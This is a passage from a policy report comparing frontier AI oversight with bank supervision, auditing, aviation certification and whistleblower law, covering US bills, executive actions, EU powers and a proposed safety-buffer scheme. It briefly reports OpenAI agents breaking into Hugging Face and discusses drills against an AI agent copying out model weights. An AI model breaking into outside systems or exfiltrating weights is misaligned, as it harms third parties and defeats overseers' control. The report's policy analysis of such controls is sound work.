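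In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Rajiv Dattani, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Each developer would share the cost of its rivals' accidents, and competitors may understand the technology better than any outside insurer. But the developers would also be setting their own rules, and might all prefer easy ones.

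Insurance works as a check on developers only if courts make them pay for harm. The Trump administration favours using liability to enforce AI safety, and in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays. A law like SB 813 would weaken insurance as a check, because an insurer has little reason to inspect a developer that nobody can sue.

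Licensed IVOs could give insurers some of the information they lack about how their clients use and govern AI. CSIS regards this lack of information as the market's most fundamental failure. If the insurer or the regulator hired the IVO, the developer could not choose a lenient one. Government would still have to deal with the rarest and worst risks, because no private insurer bears enough of the loss.

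Both schemes would have to recruit from the same small pool. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI safety outside the developers. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to do audits part-time, and letting people who recently left a developer work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. They also propose giving careful auditors some protection from lawsuits, because a small firm might otherwise avoid the riskiest companies.

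A shortage of auditors also makes bad ones harder to punish. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of trying the firm, and many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the four big accounting firms to three. A regulator would find it just as hard to disqualify an AI auditor if only two teams could audit for biological weapons risks. It should therefore avoid demanding more audits than the profession can do well, and start with the few companies whose models are most capable.

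## Government examiners and stress tests

A bank can replace its auditor, but it can't dismiss its government examiners. Examiners also have a broader job than auditors, who check whether last year's accounts follow the rules. They assess whether the bank is heading for trouble, and can make it change what it is doing before it loses any money.

### How examiners supervise a bank

American regulators have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. Smaller banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners read loan files and board minutes, question managers and can demand almost any record. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements.

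The bank may not publish its marks. Secrecy lets examiners be blunt without frightening depositors, but it also stops outsiders from judging the examiners.

If examiners find a fault, they can respond with increasing force:

1. They send the bank a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention", and expect a plan to fix it.
2. They negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement with the bank's directors.
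3. The regulator issues a public order that courts can enforce, or removes executives.
4. It restricts the bank's business.

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until its controls improved. The Fed did not have to prove that a larger Wells Fargo would fail. The cap lasted until June 2025.

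### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Supervisors spend extra time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that rank differently by size within their Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention. A bank in the top five of one district may be no bigger than a bank that ranks far lower in another. According to supervisors' time records, the top-ranked banks got more hours than their size, complexity and risk would explain.

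The researchers matched these banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks that got more attention from examiners held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, yet they grew as fast and were as profitable. But rank isn't random, and a region's leading bank may be cautious for reasons other than supervision.

A chance event gives stronger evidence that supervision reduces risk-taking. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the office's supervisory staff quit rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that institutions in that district then took more risks than those elsewhere and failed more often.

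Exam results also depend on who does the examining. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that two regulators gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loan quality and held more capital during federal turns. In states whose regulators were more lenient than the federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government bailouts.

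The researchers found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. State regulators gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Honest regulators can therefore be lenient if they feel responsible for the industry's growth as well as its safety.

Some banks have switched to a more lenient supervisor by changing their type of licence. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007 and had to sell itself to Bank of America within a year. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

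### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Examiners mostly judge a bank as it is. A stress test estimates how it would fare in a disaster. The result determines how much capital the bank needs, capital being the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In the United States the test works like this:

1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario. In 2025 unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%.
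2. It feeds each bank's data on its loans and investments into its own models and projects the losses over nine quarters.
3. It subtracts the losses from the bank's projected income and finds the lowest level that the bank's capital would reach.
4. It turns the fall in capital into a requirement that applies in normal times.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and $12 billion in capital, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses $6 billion and earns $3 billion, so the ratio falls by 3 percentage points. The bank also plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over the year, which adds 0.5 points. Its requirement is

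4.5% + max(2.5%, 3% + 0.5%) = 8%,

where 4.5% is the legal minimum and 2.5% the smallest buffer allowed. The very largest banks must hold a further surcharge. A bank that drops below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses, even if it is still profitable.

In the 2025 test's hypothetical recession, 22 banks together lost about $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. This is reassuring about a recession of that kind, but it is little evidence of how the banks would fare in disasters the test's designers didn't choose.

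Banks may also learn to predict their results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that a bank's projected losses in one year strongly predicted its projected losses in the next. A bank that can predict the test can buy assets whose risk the regulator's models underestimate. The Federal Reserve nonetheless proposed publishing its models for comment in October 2025, because banks had complained that secret models set their legal requirements. An AI regulator would also have to choose between publishing its test questions and keeping them secret.

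### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and the bank failed that day.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023) found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners downgraded its management in August 2022 and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, but still hadn't issued it seven months later. In November 2022 they told the bank that its interest-rate modelling was unreliable, but they never made the related downgrade they had planned.

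The bank's own model showed that it was breaking its limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022, the bank changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller.

The review blamed the delay partly on a change in supervisory culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022 and had some interest in blaming the earlier, lighter policy. But the 31 findings and the unfinished memorandum are documented, regardless of who was responsible for them.

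A stress test would probably not have helped. The bank's first test was due in 2024, and even a test in 2022 would not have revealed the danger, because that year's main scenario assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero.

One remedy for slow supervisors is to require them to act at fixed thresholds. Under a 1991 law, American banks face growing restrictions as their capital falls past set levels, and regulators must normally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets. These triggers work only if capital is measured accurately. Silicon Valley Bank did not hit them in time because accounting rules let it value many of its bonds at what it had paid for them.

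### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

Bank examiners at least understood what was wrong with the bank's bonds, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on aircraft manufacturers' knowledge. It lets selected employees of a manufacturer certify on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft meet the rules. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

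The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. In 2016 Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change, and the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

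The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

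Delegation can be sensible, since the people who design an aircraft know it best, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. But the FAA delegated the review of a new, safety-critical feature before its own staff understood the feature. Congress has since told the agency to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates such work.

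An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, because so much of the expertise is inside the developers.

### American testing and the export-control episode

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests models for dangerous abilities, is the closest thing the United States has to an AI examiner. A bank examiner can demand records, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that outside evaluators still see AI models only at the company's discretion. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. By the figures in the last section, auditing six developers in depth would cost about twice that.

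President Trump signed an executive order on AI in early June 2026, much of it about defence against hackers. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order's new clearinghouse, under the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

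On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Export law can apply to a product inside the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes an Axios report that the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch in July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

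In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration which laws it was relying on and which officials decided whether a model could be released. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information.

The episode showed that the government can stop a release within days, whereas bank supervisors failed to stop a problem that developed far more slowly. But bank supervisors publish the criteria for their confidential ratings, and statutes define their powers. Without published criteria, a developer can't know what it has to fix, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political favour or a punishment.

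The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### What the European Commission can inspect

The European Commission has firmer legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, in roughly this order:

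1. It asks a developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

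The Commission can also fine developers. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending it an alert.

These powers resemble an investigator's more than a resident examiner's. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission has no staff permanently inside their companies, so it may learn of a problem late. It can still demand evidence, whereas CAISI can only request it.

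### Three bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would replace the improvised American system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) |
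|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards; government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards; commerce secretary can block release |
| Stage | Revised version outlined in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |

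The original July FRONTIER Act had the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk had to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.

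The July bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, which would have ruled out a repeat of the June export controls for that purpose. These safeguards against abuse are sensible, but "imminent" is a strict standard. Examiners had 31 concerns about Silicon Valley Bank well before its failure was imminent. A bank supervisor can act on poor controls alone. Likewise, an AI regulator should be able to order a developer to fix its monitoring without having to predict a catastrophe.

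The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, as well as before release. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. These limits would resemble the cap on Wells Fargo's growth. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

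The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, after perhaps five or six more generations of models at the recent pace of a major release about every 110 days. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states could build on, so state laws could partly fill the gap until then.

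The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of IVOs from scratch. It also criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, cutting CAISI's budget would be enough to weaken oversight.

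Resident evaluators can become too deferential to the companies they oversee. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision before the financial crisis and found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they worked in. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, though they would know each company less well. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that an office with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies.

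All three bills would also put the regulator in a department whose job is to promote American business. The state bank examiners in Agarwal and colleagues' study were lenient largely because they cared about the local economy, and the commerce secretary will often hear that blocking a model helps China. An independent agency funded by its own fees would be safer, though slower to set up.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes Senate talks in September on another draft bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would override state laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than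 it is now. The proposals in Amodei's November essay are considerably stronger.

### What could take the place of capital

None of these bills includes an equivalent of the capital buffer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes one for models that developers use internally, which existing law barely covers. Instead of holding more capital, a developer with a riskier model would have to spend more money and time on safety, commission more independent audits and accept tighter limits on how it uses the model.

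Three scores would determine the size of the buffer. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. The second score counts the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access. The third, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

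Mehta gives an invented example, with thresholds chosen only for illustration. A research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, so its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the top of its estimated ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. The best idea in the proposal is that a company can be placed in a stricter tier for disclosing too little.

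The agent also fails the other two tests. The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours of testing. The agent's testers put in 1,680, but only 588 count, because the company's own staff did 1,200 of them and those hours get 30% credit. The agent scores 0.62 for consistency, below the required 0.75. The company would have to isolate the agent from most networks, stop giving it new users or tools, and bring in independent evaluators.

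One flaw in the scores that matters for misconduct is that a company could make up the missing 412 hours using only its own staff. Because staff hours earn 30% credit, this would take 1,373 hours, or about three and a half weeks for ten people. A separate minimum for independent hours would fix this.

Second, autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders, but fixed scales would be better. If a rival's system doubled the highest reach in the industry, the agent's upper estimate for reach would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Its ECAR would halve to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the agent would leave the strictest tier without having changed. In a race, this moving scale would make each model look safer as the others became more dangerous, though Mehta regards it as an advantage. Mehta's plan to tighten all buffers when the industry's capabilities surge would only partly offset this, because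 the surge index is itself based largely on ECAR.

Mehta reports no experiments and acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Nobody can audit an AI model's capabilities the way they audit a balance sheet, and no central bank can step in after a disaster. A critic could add that the scores make guesses look more precise than they are. Mehta replies that the scores are measuring tools for a pilot scheme to test and correct.

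A more fundamental difference is that capital can pay for losses after something goes wrong, while hours of testing can only reduce the chance of an accident. Capital also gives its owners a reason to be careful, because their money is lost first. Of Mehta's substitutes, the limits on a model's reach come closest to capital, because they reduce the damage from an accident even if every test missed the problem.

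Mehta also proposes exercises that could serve as stress tests, such as a simulated theft through a company's own AI agent, and would use the results to adjust the buffers. Suppose a trained model's files take up 2 terabytes, and drills show that staff need six hours to notice and stop an agent copying them out. A regulator that wanted a tenfold margin could cap the data leaving the part of the network that holds the files at about 9 megabytes a second, so that copying would take 60 hours. The drill corresponds to the hypothetical recession in a bank's stress test, and the spare 54 hours to the bank's capital.

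OpenAI took 11 days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At that response time, the same rule would cap the traffic at about 0.2 megabytes a second, and the company would probably find it cheaper to improve its monitoring. Extra time to respond would not help if a chatbot gave one user instructions for a biological weapon, because the developer can no longer prevent the harm once the answer appears.

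## Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees often come across misconduct in their ordinary work that examiners might not know to look for. American regulators had argued with Volkswagen for more than a year before one of its employees told them that the cars behaved differently on test rollers. Whistleblower programmes try to make such disclosures more common.

### How the SEC pays for tips

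The best-known programme belongs to the SEC. Congress set it up in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. A successful tip goes through five stages:

1. Somebody sends the SEC information about a possible breach of securities law. They need not work for the company. If they want to stay anonymous they must go through a lawyer, and they tell the SEC who they are only before it pays them.
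2. Staff sift the tips and pass the promising ones to investigators, who may come back with questions.
3. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award.
4. The SEC checks that the person came forward voluntarily and that their information contributed to the case.
5. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The payment comes from a fund that earlier offenders' sanctions have filled.

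The SEC pays a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, or $1 million to $3 million if a company pays a $10 million sanction. Important information and help with the investigation raise the percentage, and reporting the problem inside the company can too. Waiting too long or taking part in the misconduct lowers it. Even a good tip earns nothing if the SEC collects no money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

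Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation. A fired whistleblower can sue for their job back and twice their lost pay. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only their manager has to rely on the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so a cautious employee has a reason to contact the SEC before giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

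The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that barred clients from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. The rule also applies to privately held companies. One of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

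### What the programme has paid lately

In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, though two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275, so about one applicant in seven succeeded. It also barred five people from its whistleblower programme for filing frivolous claims.

SEC whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August 2026 it had awarded $88 million, but three people received nearly 90% of that, and at least 14 of the others got less than $500,000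 each. Contrary to Wang's title, those three large awards made the average higher than the year before, although the typical award shrank.

Yearly totals vary a lot, since one whistleblower received $279 million in 2023, but the fall is still large without that award. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that large awards bring in senior executives. His argument is reasonable because executives know the most and have the most to lose, though he campaigns for whistleblowers and would be expected to make it.

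### Whether rewards and hotlines work

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales looked at who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The programme described above did not exist yet, but whistleblowers in health care could already earn rewards under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private people sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered, and the government buys a great deal of health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

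Rewards are probably not the whole reason for that gap, since a hospital billing clerk can recognise a false invoice more easily than a factory worker can recognise false accounts. Reporting also carries risks for employees. Of those in the study whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether rewards also prevent fraud in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Staff at some companies could already earn rewards under state laws, which applied where a state's pension fund held the company's shares. At other companies, the Dodd-Frank rewards were new. After 2010, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison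 because both groups went through the same recovery and wider reforms.

Many whistleblowers never contact a regulator. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal hotline reports from employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. The hotlines might not be the cause, since good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Even so, a regulator shouldn't punish an AI developer for having a busy hotline, and should worry more about a large developer whose hotline nobody uses.

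### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because the sources clearly show retaliation in 17 cases and are unclear in three others. Employers unjustly dismissed between 20% and 30%, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half, though at least 17% did better afterwards.

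Of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample, at least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also held a grudge. Money played a part in only 27% of cases, but just four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample therefore can't show how well rewards work, and Beri and Baker base their recommendation of rewards on experiments and economic theory.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases.

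The sample has serious limits as a guide to policy. It contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded and became well known. Retaliation attracts more news coverage than a quiet correction, so the retaliation rate among all whistleblowers may be lower than in the sample. Anonymous reporting is almost certainly more common than the sample's 13%, because anonymous people seldom become famous. The sample also leaves out everyone who was too frightened to report. Even if it were representative, 30 cases would be compatible with a retaliation rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

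### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the promise covered even criticism based on public facts. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it.

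Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher there, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke its rules, including by making staff give up whistleblower awards, the practice for which Monolith Resources had paid a penalty.

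In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

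Retaliation is hard to prove, even when the timing looks suspicious. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose that if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law should presume retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has this rule.

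### What the laws protect

The main laws and the leading federal bill differ in who may report and what they may report. None of them pays a reward.

| Law or bill | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and labour code | Any employee, for breaches of law; only staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents, for dangers that break no law | Breaches of any law, including SB 53; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
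| New York's labour law, on which the RAISE Act relies | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

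SB 53 usefully requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with making companies post workplace notices of employees' rights.

The bill's whistleblower protections shrank shortly before it passed. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, compared drafts and found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protections for contractors and board members, and that only staff in certain safety roles remained protected when reporting dangers. When asked who had wanted the changes, Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, could not recall the details, and Wiener's office declined to name those involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored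 the bill, said developers had worried about trade secrets and about insiders using the protections unfairly.

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, as LawAI explains. A junior engineer who learns that a large developer has misdescribed its tests, broken its safety framework or failed to report an incident is protected when telling the state's attorney general. The law does leave out contractors, but the San Francisco Public Press was too pessimistic about employees when it concluded that the law excludes most people who work for AI companies.

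When there is no such breach, the employee must rely on the narrower protection, which requires a job that it covers and reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a "catastrophic" risk. Both deaths and serious injuries count towards the law's threshold of 50 people, but few employees could say with confidence whether an untested model might injure 40 people or 60. If a company retaliates, California can fine it at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as large. The employee can also sue for damages, which is a more serious deterrent.

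The EU's protections reach further in some ways. Its AI Office opened an encrypted online channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous tips, and its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which matters because, as LawAI notes, couples often both work in AI. It allows people to go public in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

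The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give the United States a national rule. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It has not become law, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026. A month earlier, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote.

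A broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would also extend the states' bans on retaliation nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the draft's whistleblower section its best-thought-out part, because it would cover the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights.

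### Dangers that break no law

Financial whistleblowers can usually point to a rule, such as an accounting standard, but AI employees may see a danger before lawmakers have prohibited it.

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks with a little manipulation. Under pressure to release it, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Before SB 53, when they were writing, it was doubtful whether an employee who told the government would have had any protection.

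SB 53 now covers the misrepresentation in this case. It bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so an employee could report one. But the company might release the model without saying anything false. SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a human attacker would be directing it. Even a member of the company's safety team might then have no protected way to warn the state, unless the company had broken its own safety framework. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

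The usual proposal is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not anyone has broken a law. American federal employees have had this protection for decades, and New York extends it to employees of private companies. The federal bill uses the same phrase but protects employees only if the company also failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition. Under it, an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial.

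This gap is smaller in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. A general duty like this helps whistleblowers as well as regulators because it gives them a rule to cite.

Even when the law protects whistleblowers, their warnings do little if the officials who receive them can't act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. People who suspect that nobody will act have little reason to risk their careers, so the body that receives warnings should also have the power to inspect the company.

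### When the fine is smaller than the employee's shares

SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. If California copied the SEC's awards of 10% to 30% of the sanction, a whistleblower whose report led to that maximum penalty would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. If the state also copied the SEC's threshold, the whistleblower would receive nothing, because the sanction has to be above $1 million.

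The largest possible award, $300,000, would be worth about six and a half months' pay to an Anthropic engineer on the median salary and equity, though it would be a lot of money for most workers. Engineers at the company reported median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to figures cited by Gitau and colleagues.

The comparison is worse once the odds come in. Let F be the fine, s the share that goes to the whistleblower and p the chance that a tip leads to a fine. Let E be the equity at stake and r the chance of losing it. Reporting pays, in money terms, only if

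psF > rE.

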